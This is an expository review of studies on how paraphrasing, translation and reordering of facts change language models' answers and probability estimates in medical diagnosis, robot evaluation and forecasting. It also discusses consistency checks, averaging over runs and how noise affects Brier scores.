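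The reworded phrases also seem to have had limited influence on the choices. Even reversing them left more than three-quarters of the choices unchanged, so rewording them was unlikely to change many. A stronger test would reword the facts that decide the case.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) similarly reports no reliable shift in average choices for 262 reworded prompts about what to protect, such as a watercolour or a dog left out in the rain. Four models answered each prompt four times. The average could stay the same even if individual choices changed, because some rewordings could shift choices toward the dog and others toward the painting.

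### Changed answers with the same accuracy

Smaller models have been less stable. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, gave four models, one of them text-only, multiple-choice questions about tissue slides. Paraphrasing the questions changed between 8% and 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy, so changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right must have roughly cancelled out.

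Even SlideChat, the most stable of the four models, changed about a quarter of its answers when only the framing sentence in the prompt varied.

In a related test, SlideChat answered 74.8% of the questions correctly with the tissue slide and 74.4% without it. Its accuracy therefore came almost entirely from the questions and from patterns learned in training, so a good score on paraphrased questions does not show that it was using the slide.

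In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 600 medical questions. Each question appeared in five styles: the original, a formal version, a plain-language version, a bare version and one that told the model to act as a physician. The models ran at temperature zero, with answers limited to ten tokens. The consistency score is the share of a model's five answers to a question that match the most common one.

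The four models trained to follow instructions had average scores between 0.70 and 0.89 across datasets. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that picked one of four options at random each time would score about 0.50. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, Phi-3 Mini gave the same answer in all five styles for only 20% of the questions.

Gemma 2 was the most consistent of the four models and also the least accurate. It gave the same wrong answer in every style for 77 of the 200 MedQA questions. A doctor who checks such a model by rephrasing the question would get the same wrong answer again and might trust it more.

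The five styles are not equally good tests of wording, because one tells the model to act as a physician, which changes the task as well as the phrasing. Hariprasad concludes that this style consistently reduced accuracy, but on one of the study's three datasets, Llama 3.2 scored 65% in this style, its highest score in any style.

### The same patients in English and Polish

Translation rewords a whole case while keeping its facts. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026) gave six models 30 case descriptions in two languages. Professional translators checked the translations by translating them back. Physicians scored each response out of 24 for its diagnoses, reasoning and recommended tests, and for whether it correctly identified the need for hospital care.

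| Model | English score minus Polish score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.02 | −2.06 to 2.03 |
| Bielik | 0.35 | −1.70 to 2.40 |
| OpenBioLLM | 2.78 | 0.74 to 4.83 |
| Meditron3 | 4.57 | 2.52 to 6.61 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.97 | 2.92 to 7.01 |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.73 | 4.69 to 8.78 |

Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the large gaps. When the researchers ran Llama 3.3 again, its average score moved by about half a point in Polish and 0.3 points in English, while the gap between the languages was five points.

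Of the two models without a detectable gap between languages, GPT-5 averaged about 19 points in each language, and Bielik, a model developed for Polish, averaged only about 11. A model with equal averages can still give different advice for the same patient when the language changes.

A translated case tests both a model's sensitivity to wording and its ability to read the language. If a model misses a fact in a Polish translation, its lower score reflects lost information. The remedy might then be better training in Polish or a translation step, rather than averaging over paraphrases.

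### Why the findings differ

These studies used different models, tasks and measures, so comparing their results cannot isolate a cause. But some experiments varied one factor at a time, and their results support some explanations better than others.

Model size explains little of the difference. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) showed models a robot attempting a task and had them score its progress from 1 to 5. They kept the robot's movements the same but reworded the goal, for example from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". They counted a reversal when the same attempt got a failing score under one wording and a passing score under another.

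When the researchers replaced words with synonyms, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model reversed its judgment on 12% of attempts, and the 27-billion-parameter model did so on 18%. The larger Llama 4 model reversed its judgment less often than the smaller one. Two models trained specifically to score robots had the lowest rate, 3%, with only 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Phrasing still affects larger models' results in other tasks. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared models' accuracy on English and Spanish versions of the same science questions. Scoring several paraphrases of each answer option cut the accuracy gap between the languages from 4.4 to 1.9 percentage points for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, and from 4.0 to 2.7 for a Nemotron model with 120 billion. Part of the gap therefore came from how the options were phrased.

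Increasing a model's size can also stabilize its answers more than its probabilities. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) added typing errors to French questions or removed accents and apostrophes. These edits are not paraphrases, but the study measured changes in both answers and probabilities.

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8 points | 0.018 |
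| Qwen3 14B | 1.3 points | 0.009 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.7 points | 0.013 |

When cases were reworded, accuracy fell less in larger models, but the largest model's probabilities worsened more than the middle-sized model's. A test that counts only correct answers would not detect this.

There is little evidence so far that **room to reason** explains why estimates change when a case is reworded. Jeung and colleagues found that explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce reversals. Potash compared the three wordings of each question and found that the gap was neither larger nor smaller for wordings that led to more reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol, whose gap varied least, used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900.

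Neither result shows what would happen if the small medical models had more room to reason. Hariprasad's ten-token limit left almost no room for reasoning, and Alkaeed and colleagues did not let their small models reason either. A direct test would give the same models the same reworded cases with reasoning switched on and off.

The best-supported explanation for why rewording changes an answer is that the estimate was already close to a decision threshold. Suppose rewording a patient's description makes the estimate vary with a standard deviation of 0.37 in log-odds, as in the hospital's worked example. If the patient's average estimate is 13%, about one description in five would fall below the 10% threshold. If the average is 30%, the same variation would put fewer than one in a thousand below it.

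In two experiments, the answers that changed after rewording tended to be ones the model was less certain of. In the French study, Yu and colleagues found that changed answers were concentrated in the quarter of questions where the model's original answer had the smallest lead. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about medical images. After the model had extra training, paraphrases changed 114 of its 861 answers. In 82% of pairs of one changed and one unchanged answer, the model was less certain of the changed one.

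This may also explain why the choices in the study by Chandak and colleagues were so stable. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes from 25 physicians, yet most models chose the same option almost every time. A case on which doctors disagree can still be far from the point where a model would switch options. The models' probabilities could still have shifted without changing their choices.

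Wording may affect a model's estimate more when the evidence is given in words than when it is given in numbers. When a question supplies every rate, the model only has to calculate. If a symptom is described as "usually" present, the model has to choose a number, and the phrasing of the question may influence its choice. In Potash's results, the gap varied more across wordings for verbal items than for numerical ones in six of the seven models. For Opus, the variation rose from 0.07 on numerical items to 0.43 on verbal items.

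Grok showed the opposite pattern. The comparison uses 32 numerical and 51 verbal gaps per model. The two groups also contained different mixes of tasks, so Potash treats the breakdown as suggestive. If the explanation is right, rewording a patient's history should change a model's estimate more than rewording a table of test results.

How often a judgment flips also depends on the kind of rewording. GPT-5.1 reversed its judgment of the robot on 15% of attempts when the researchers replaced words, on 20% when they restructured the sentence, and on 30% when they switched between describing the action and describing the finished state. Chandak and colleagues graded their rewrites by the share of words changed, but this explained less than 0.3% of the variation in flip rates. The share of words changed may therefore be a poor measure of how much a rewrite affects a model's judgment.

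*PSF-Med* (2026) traced one such effect inside a model that reads medical images. An internal feature was much more active for formal questions, such as "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?", than for casual ones, such as "Does this show a big heart?" When the feature was active, the model leaned towards "No". Changes in the feature's activity correlated with shifts in the balance between "Yes" and "No" (r = 0.71).

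Removing the feature's contribution undid about 45% of the shift on average, which is stronger evidence than the correlation that the feature helps cause the shift. But it fully reversed only 23 of 158 changed answers, so formality explains only part of the shift, even in this model.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how often their models changed an answer when given the original question again, so some of the 8% to 23% may be noise. This missing baseline may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

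Noise from random sampling cannot explain all of the instability in small models, however. Neither Hariprasad nor Alkaeed and colleagues used it, yet their models still changed many answers.

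## What happens when the facts are put in another order

Reordering the sentences in a description can change a model's estimate even if their wording stays the same. In the hospital's test, the estimates averaged just under 10% when the note began with the normal ECG and just under 13% when it began with the woman's age. But the two notes also differ slightly in wording, so a clean test would reorder the sentences without editing them.

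### When order is part of the evidence

Reordering a list of blood results does not change its meaning, but reordering the events of an illness does, unless the events are dated. "Temperature 39.1 on Monday" and "37.4 on Tuesday" describe the same falling fever whichever comes first.

Words that refer to a position cause a similar problem. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested models that take both text and images. In one dataset, 52 of 70 questions referred to the position of an image, so shuffling the images could change the correct answer. They excluded these questions from their main results, along with 5 of 200 in a second dataset.

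The order of a medical history can also reveal what the doctor was thinking, since doctors rarely request a biopsy before they suspect something. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, therefore shuffled findings within each stage of the investigation first, and across stages only when they needed more orderings. Even in a plain list, a doctor may put the most worrying result at the top. A tester can remove this hint by telling the model that the order is random.

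### Why position affects how much a fact counts

Most language models process text from left to right, so their internal representation of each finding can depend on the text before it but not on the text after it. They also receive information about the position of each token. Earlier research found that models make less use of facts in the middle of a long text.

Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, developed a theory of these effects for evidence whose order should not matter. In its simplest form, the model's log-odds are

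a + w₁ψ(position of fact 1) + w₂ψ(position of fact 2) + …

Here a is the part that does not depend on order, each w is the weight of a fact, and ψ is the contribution of a position. If all the weights were equal, order would have no effect, because the contributions of the positions would add up to the same total. Order matters when a fact with a large weight trades places with one with a small weight.

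Training does not necessarily stop a model's estimate from changing with the order of the facts. It rewards a model for predicting well on average over many texts, which present facts in many orders. Chlon and colleagues argue that a model can therefore be close to optimal on average while its estimate for any single order is inaccurate.

A model can be nearly optimal and still give different estimates when the facts are reordered. Suppose the true risk is 12%, and the model gives 8% under one order and 16% under another. Its average log loss, the penalty used in training, is about 0.375, compared with 0.367 for a model that always gives 12%. Removing the difference would reduce the loss by only about 2%, even though the patient's estimated risk doubles from one order to the other. At the lowest possible average loss, however, every order would have to give 12%, because no order could do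 better than the optimum to offset one that did worse.

### Does the effect grow with the number of facts?

Chlon and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average difference between orders. They assume that a fact's position matters less and less further down the list. Moving a fact from position t to position t + 1 changes the log-odds by at most C/t, where C depends on the fact. They also assume that the values of C for all the facts have a fixed total. For n facts, the average difference between the estimates for two random orders is then at most

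(total C / 4) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1))

Dividing by 4 converts log-odds to probability, since a small change in log-odds changes a probability by at most a quarter as much. The sum in brackets grows like the natural logarithm of n. The limit grows faster if the effect of position fades more slowly than 1/t, and levels off if it fades more quickly.

Suppose one fact has all the weight and C is 0.2. The next table compares the theorem's limit with a tighter limit for this special case.

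| Number of facts | Limit from the theorem | Limit with one decisive fact |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 16 | 16.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 64 | 23.6 points | 4.9 points |

The theorem's limit is loose because it allows for the fact moving the whole length of the list in every comparison, and switching between two random orders usually moves it a shorter distance. The shift in log-odds, averaged over all pairs of positions, is at most 0.2 × (1 − 1/n), which never exceeds 0.2. In this simple model, the typical shift levels off as the list gets longer, and only the gap between the best and worst positions can keep growing logarithmically.

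To test the theory, the researchers gave two small models, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, 3,059 questions, each with two possible answers and 3 to 60 short passages of evidence. They presented each question's passages in 16 orders and read the probabilities of the two answers from the models' token probabilities. They divided the list of passages into six sections and moved each passage only within its own section, so a passage near the start stayed near the start.

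The average deviation rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages, which accounted for 74% of the variation between list lengths for Qwen and 52% for Llama. This is consistent with the theorem but does not confirm its assumption, because the theorem sets only an upper limit, which also allows slower growth or none. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the reported slope for Qwen, 0.377, would mean a rise of 1.13 between 3 and 60 passages, while a probability can only range from 0 to 1.

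### Averaging over orders

If the order of the facts should not matter, a tester can submit them in several orders and average the estimates. Suppose a model assigns the correct answer a probability of 60% under one order and 90% under another. The log losses are 0.51 and 0.11, which average 0.31. The average probability, 75%, has a log loss of 0.29, which is 0.02 lower.

In the experiment by Chlon and colleagues, averaging the estimates across orders produced a mean gain of 0.104 for Qwen and 0.010 for Llama. This gain can never be negative, because the logarithm is concave, and the researchers calculated it for the answer each model had preferred in the original order, whether or not that answer was correct. The gains therefore measure how much the orders disagreed, not how much averaging improved accuracy. Concavity does guarantee that the averaged estimate's log loss is, on average, no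 worse than that of a randomly chosen order, but averaging does not remove an error that all the orders share.

Weighting the different orders optimally instead of equally improved the log loss by less than 0.0001, so a simple average worked about as well.

Paruchuri and colleagues measured accuracy, combining answers from different orders by majority vote instead of averaging probabilities. Across 26 combinations of model and test, accuracy was 62.9% with one order, 64.8% with a vote over three orders and 64.0% with a vote over six. Even choosing the best order with hindsight would have given 67.4%, so most of the errors had causes other than order.

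A hospital that already submits each list of findings four times can use a different order each time. Averaging the four estimates then reduces both resampling noise and order effects without extra submissions, but the hospital can no longer tell how much of the variation comes from each.

### Diagnoses that depend on which fact comes first

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested models on 2,400 real patient cases. According to a later review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, they found that the models were sensitive to the amount and order of clinical information.

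In a September 2026 study, Feng and colleagues separated two ways order can matter. They turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 findings each and revealed one finding at a time. After each finding, a model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. Three other language models had marked the earliest point where the findings ruled out every diagnosis but one, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. They then shuffled the findings before that point and kept the rest in their original order.

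Across nine models, reordering the facts changed between 29.0% and 52.9% of final outcomes. An outcome counted as changed if the model gave a different diagnosis, or gave one in only one of the orders. Many of the models chose a diagnosis early, so these figures do not measure how they respond to identical information. A model that stops after five findings in each order may have seen two different sets of five. Qwen3 8B chose before the marked point in 99% of cases.

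The researchers therefore looked separately at pairs of runs that both reached the marked point and so had received the same findings. At that point, they compared the probabilities the model gave the ten diagnoses, read from its tokens. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 0.69 for probabilities that do not overlap.

| Model | Cases | Average divergence | Different outcomes |
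|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 76 | 0.016 | 6.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 420 | 0.009 | 13.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 635 | 0.044 | 15.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 807 | 0.017 | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 780 | 0.015 | 20.6% |

Outcomes differed in 6.2% to 20.6% of cases, excluding Qwen3 8B, which had only seven such cases. Feng and colleagues describe the probabilities as similar. This is true for most models, but the divergence scale makes differences look smaller than they are. If two diagnoses are tied at 50% and one rises to 63%, the divergence is about 0.009. If it rises to 78%, the divergence is about 0.044. The averages could also come from many cases with no change and a few with a large change.

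Still, the divergence does not reliably predict how often outcomes differ. Qwen3.8 27B had the lowest average divergence of the nine models, yet 13% of its outcomes differed, which a tester who compared only its probabilities would have missed.

One likely reason is that the models also had to decide when to stop. A model may rank the same diagnosis first under both orders but choose it in one run and keep waiting in the other. DeepSeek and the two Kimi models, which ended about a third of all cases without a diagnosis, had the three highest rates of different outcomes among these pairs. Some of the changes could also come from near ties between diagnoses or from resampling noise, which these rates include.

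When the researchers changed only which letter stood for which diagnosis, 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes changed, so the models were also unstable when the order of the findings stayed the same.

A further experiment supports the idea that stopping is a large part of the problem. Feng and colleagues added a system that looks up how to tell similar diseases apart and calls the model a second time to check the evidence before accepting a diagnosis. In the five models tested this way, the share of diagnoses that changed after reordering fell from 28–45% to 1–5%. The system did several things at once, so the check may not account for the whole drop.

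The hospital therefore needs to test the whole procedure as well as the estimate. If its model receives a patient's record line by line and can recommend discharge at any point, a normal ECG on the first line may end the assessment before the model receives the line about diabetes. Comparing estimates from complete notes would not reveal this.

### The same facts in reverse

Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, reports what looks like a large order effect. Ling gave DeepSeek V3.2 100 complete cases without the diagnosis and had it rank the six most useful facts in each. In separate calls, the model then diagnosed each case from the first fact alone, the first two, and so on up to six. Accuracy averaged 70.3% when the most useful facts came first and 44.3% when Ling reversed the list.

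But most of these comparisons involve different facts. After two steps, one list contains the two most useful of the six facts and the other contains the two least useful. The lists match only at the last step, and the published averages do not show how accurate the model was at that step. The drop of 26 points therefore mainly shows how much less accurate the model is when the key facts come late.

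In one of Ling's cases, the diagnosis did change when the same facts were reordered. A woman had a long-standing lump on her shin, and the model had been given three facts about it, that shaving irritated it, that it did not hurt and where it was. The model never reached the correct diagnosis, a harmless skin growth, with the facts in their original order, but it did after Ling reordered them. This single case could be noise, since 11% of diagnoses switched between right and wrong when Ling repeated them in another part of the study.

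Ling also asked the model for probabilities. For each of 120 descriptions, the model divided 100% among a fixed list of diagnoses. Ling then repeated the request unchanged, listed the diagnoses in another order, or paraphrased the instructions. The unchanged repeats provide a baseline for measuring the effect of reordering.

| Change | Same leading diagnosis | Rank correlation of the correct diagnosis's probability |
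|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0.87 |
| Diagnoses in another order | 65% | 0.81 |
| Instructions paraphrased | 67% | 0.68 |

The leading diagnosis changed in a quarter of the repeats even at temperature zero, and reordering the list of possible answers raised that rate by about ten percentage points. The table does not cover changes in the order of the patient's facts.

### Answer options, passages and images

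The June 2026 audit by Paruchuri and colleagues covers more models and more kinds of input. They tested 18 models on 12 datasets, showed each question in six orders, and counted a question as changed if any of the six answers differed. They recorded answers, not probabilities.

| What the researchers reordered | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 11% | 36% |
| Passages of evidence | 13% | 41% |
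| Ranked documents | 8% | 26% |
| Images | 10% | 24% |
| Text and images together | 25% | 50% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most stable, with an average of 13.4%. These rates are higher than they would be for a single reordering because each question was asked in six orders. For the last row, a language model judged whether the answers differed, which adds some error.

More capable models changed their answers less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between ability and how often answers changed. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the researchers estimated ability from the same answers, and a model that is right under every order never changes its answer.

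Two Gemini models were also given the original order six times at temperature zero. On questions about medical images, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more than one answer to 3% of the questions when the order stayed the same and to 10% when it changed. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 10% and 14%. On medical questions with passages of evidence, they were 11% and 20% for Pro and 15% and 21% for Flash. Noise alone could therefore account for about 30% to 70% of the changed answers in these tests. The other 16 models were not tested this way, so their rates are upper limits on the effect of order.

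The audit also offers some evidence on whether reasoning helps, a question that studies of rewording have left open. On the medical questions with passages, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens cut the share of changed answers from 41% to 28%. On an easier test with reordered answer options, the share stayed around 10%. But in the study by Feng and colleagues, reasoning made models choose a diagnosis earlier, often before they had seen the decisive finding. Reasoning may therefore help when the model has all the facts from the start and hurt when it can answer before seeing them all.

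### The order in which several probabilities are requested

A tester can leave the case untouched and still change the estimate by asking for several probabilities in a different order. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, describe a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and 2025, for three things:

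- the prior, the probability that each person is the doctor;
- the posterior, the same probability after learning that one of them had recently performed surgery;
- the likelihoods, the shares of doctors and nurses who perform surgery.

Claude was asked for the likelihoods first in half of the conversations and last in the other half. All 210 of its posteriors were exactly 100% when the likelihoods came first, while the median posterior was 95% when they came last.

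Bayes' rule explains why the first answer can fix the last. It says that

posterior odds = prior odds × (share of doctors who perform surgery / share of nurses who do)

In at least 99% of conversations, the models gave 0% as the share of nurses who perform surgery. Given that answer, the only coherent posterior probability that the person is a doctor is 100%. A posterior of 95% would fit different answers, such as even prior odds with 30% of doctors and 1.5% of nurses performing surgery. When Claude gave a posterior of 95% and then gave 0% for nurses, its answers contradicted each other.

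Asking for the likelihoods first made Claude's answers more coherent, but not necessarily more accurate. A posterior of 100% rules out both a nurse who assisted in an operation and a mistake in the report, and no later evidence could lower it under Bayes' rule.

The effect was large for both Claude and GPT-4o, and smaller for 294 people who had done the same task in an earlier study. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for the people.

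Changing the order of questions in a conversation differs from shuffling a patient's test results, because the model bases each answer partly on its earlier answers. Two conversations that ask the same questions in different orders therefore no longer contain the same information by the time the model gives its posterior. A hospital that wants a patient's risk of a heart attack, her risk of readmission and her expected length of stay should request each in a separate conversation, or always ask for them in the same order and test the model in that order.

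## What inconsistency means for forecasting

Nobody can score a forecast about 2035 until 2035, but a tester can check today whether a model gives the same forecast for two wordings of the question. This is why people who evaluate forecasting models are interested in consistency. They can also test a model on past questions, but the outcomes may be in its training data. Paleka and colleagues add that some new kinds of question have no useful past examples, as was true of pandemics before 2020.

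### The first tests on language models

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for models whose answers people cannot check, and applied it to forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They took 104 forecasting questions from the Autocast dataset, had GPT-4 write three paraphrases of each, and removed the bad paraphrases by hand. One pair asked in different words whether Cavendish bananas would drop below half of world banana exports by 2035. They ran the models several times on each version at temperature zero and took the median answer.

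For GPT-4, the largest gap between versions of a question averaged 13 percentage points and exceeded 20 points for 12.5% of the questions. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it averaged 21 points and exceeded 20 points for 31% of the questions. The researchers also asked exactly the same question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the gaps above 20 points, so most of the large gaps came from differences in wording.

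Fluri and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with instructions. When they told GPT-4 to restate each question in a standard form before answering, the number of questions with a large gap between paraphrases went from 13 to 15. When they told it to answer each question together with its opposite, the share of pairs whose probabilities added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. This clearly made the model more coherent, but the number of questions with a large gap between paraphrases rose from 13 to 18, possibly by chance.

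The same paper shows that strong performance does not rule out large inconsistencies. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board leaves the game unchanged. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, doing so moved Leela's rating by more than 0.25. Giving the program eight times as much search reduced its failures on the checks by a factor of only three to seven.

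### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

A consistency check is more useful if it also predicts accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this in 2024 with eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, some of them both with and without written reasoning. They used two sets of questions whose answers became known in the summer of 2024, after the models' training data ended:

- 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and
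- 1,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles.

Questions written from news articles tend to have the answer "yes", because the articles report things that happened. The researchers therefore had a model replace key names in some questions to create new ones about similar events that might not have happened.

GPT-4o turned these questions into groups linked by a rule of probability, such as a question and its paraphrase. Another model call rejected groups that did not fit the rule. The forecasters answered each question in a separate query, so they could not adjust an answer to agree with an earlier one. For each of the ten rules, most forecasters received 200 groups from the sites and 300 from the news.

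On the arbitrage measure, which is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, o1-mini failed the paraphrase check on 56% of the question pairs from the sites and 53% of those from the news. A pair of forecasts at 50% and 60% just fails. The average violation on the sites' questions was 0.07, the same as for forecasts of 37% and 63%, although a few very large gaps can raise such an average. These rates are weak evidence about current models because OpenAI released o1-mini in 2024. They also combine wording effects with resampling noise, and only a model checked the paraphrases.

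The next table shows the correlation between forecasters' average violation and their Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Errors on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

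The conditional check uses three forecasts. If a party has a 40% chance of winning an election and a 50% chance of passing a tax law if it wins, then the chance that it wins and passes the law must be 20%.

On this evidence, paraphrase consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy. It predicted accuracy on the sites' questions about as well as a general knowledge test did, but barely predicted it on the news questions. One reason is that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes both the paraphrase and negation checks. It would usually fail the conditional check, because it would give a 50% chance of both events happening when its other answers imply 25%. To pass that check, a model has to recognise how two events are related, which is also part of forecasting well.

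The correlations are imprecise because there were few forecasters. With a dozen independent forecasters, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.57 would run from about 0 to 0.86, and the interval around 0.13 from about −0.5 to 0.65. The difference between the two sets of questions could therefore be due to chance. The result for the conditional check is firmer, since the interval around its correlation of 0.92 would start at about 0.7 and a similar check with three linked events also did well on both sets. Because these correlations are across forecasters, they do not show whether a particular forecast is more likely to be wrong when a paraphrase of the question gets a different answer.

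### Repairing forecasts by arbitrage

If inconsistent forecasts contain errors, making them consistent might make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program paraphrases a question, gets a forecast for both versions, and replaces the original forecast with the midpoint of the two in log-odds. For paraphrases, this midpoint is the price that gives an arbitrage trader the largest guaranteed profit.

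A repaired forecaster can still be inconsistent. Suppose a model gives 50% for a question, 60% for its paraphrase and 70% for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Repairing the first forecast gives about 55%, and repairing the second gives about 65%, so the two still differ by ten points. The researchers therefore repeated the repair up to four times, applying each new round to the previous round's forecasts. Each round doubles the number of forecasts needed, so four rounds take up to 16.

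The repair made forecasts more consistent on the rules it targeted, and more rounds helped further. The gain was largest for negation, followed by paraphrases. But neither accuracy nor consistency on other rules reliably improved.

This is surprising at first because, for paraphrases, the repair is guaranteed to reduce the total log loss of the two forecasts, whether or not the event happens. The trader's profit equals that reduction. However, the guarantee applies only to the total, so if the forecast for the original question was the better of the two, the repair makes it worse. The repair can also worsen the Brier score. For example, it changes forecasts of 1% and 11% to 3.4%, which raises the average Brier score from 0.89 to 0.93 if the event happens. When the forecasts are close, the gain in log loss is small. For 50% and 60%, it averages 0.005 per forecast, which would be hard to detect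 with a few hundred questions.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same difficulty with an election. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These cannot both be right, and the smallest change that makes them consistent sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the change makes it wrong. The total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, but someone who needed only the first forecast gets a worse one.

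They propose examining why the forecasts disagree. They gave GPT-5.1 web search and asked it 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test, along with related questions written by Claude Opus 4.7. The related questions covered the opposite event, competing outcomes, and stricter or looser versions of the event, but did not include paraphrases. They then trained a smaller Qwen model to produce new forecasts from the original ones and the reasoning behind them, rewarding accuracy and penalising inconsistency.

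| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the rule that probabilities add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

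The trained model improved both accuracy and consistency, which the arbitrage repair had not reliably done. But the last two rows suggest that greater consistency did not cause the gain in accuracy. The model was just as accurate without the penalty for inconsistency, and removing the reasoning eliminated most of the accuracy gain while leaving the model nearly as consistent. The trained model's Brier score was also not statistically significantly better than that of a plain average of ten runs.

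### What noise costs

The success of a plain average has a simple explanation, because random variation always makes the expected Brier score worse. Suppose a model's forecast p varies from run to run, with mean m and variance σ². The outcome y is 1 or 0. The error of one run can be split into two parts:

p − y = (p − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(p − y)² = (p − m)² + 2(p − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

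Now take the average over runs. The first term on the right becomes the variance σ². The middle term becomes zero, because p − m averages zero and m − y is the same in every run. This leaves

expected Brier score = (m − y)² + σ²

The average Brier score of a model's forecasts for a case equals the score of the average forecast plus the variance of the forecasts, which is the error added by noise. For example, suppose a model gives 60% in one run and 80% in another, and the event happens. The Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is the variance, since each forecast is ten percentage points from the average.

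| Standard deviation across runs | Cost in Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.0004 |
| 4 points | 0.0016 |
| 10 points | 0.0100 |
| 20 points | 0.0400 |

The error that inconsistency adds to a forecast grows with the square of the standard deviation and does not depend on the outcome or on how accurate the average forecast is. Averaging k independent runs divides this added error by k but leaves the error of the average forecast unchanged.

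Differences in wording add error in the same way. If two paraphrases get forecasts that differ by a gap g, each is g/2 from their midpoint, so using one of them at random adds g²/4 to the expected squared error compared with using the midpoint. For 50% and 60%, which just fail the check by Paleka and colleagues, this is only 0.0025. The added error is never more than a quarter of the arbitrage measure, so o1-mini's average violation of 0.07 added at most about 0.02. This helps to explain why paraphrase consistency is such a weak guide to accuracy. Most of a forecaster's score depends on how far its average forecast is from the outcome, which the check does not measure.

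### How steady newer forecasters are

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested how much the instructions matter in Prophet Arena, a test that uses live questions from prediction markets. They gave five models 100 events with the standard instructions, a shorter version, a longer version and one that Grok 4 rewrote. Each model's Brier scores under the four versions differed by no more than about 0.01, and the authors conclude that the models are robust to such changes.

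An average score can stay the same even when individual forecasts change. Yang and colleagues also scored the average of the four forecasts, so the variance formula can be used in reverse. The variance between the four versions equals the amount by which this averaged forecast beats the typical single forecast.

| Model | Mean of the four Brier scores | Brier score of the averaged forecast | Implied standard deviation |
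|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.162 | 0.160 | 4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.172 | 0.170 | 4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 | 0.165 | 5 points |
| Grok 4 | 0.180 | 0.177 | 5 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.196 | 0.192 | 6 points |

The last column is approximate because the published scores have only three decimals, and rounding could shift it by up to two points. It also includes resampling noise. Still, forecasts typically moved by around five points when the instructions changed, even though the scores looked stable. The questions' wording stayed the same throughout, so the result does not show how the models would respond to paraphrases.

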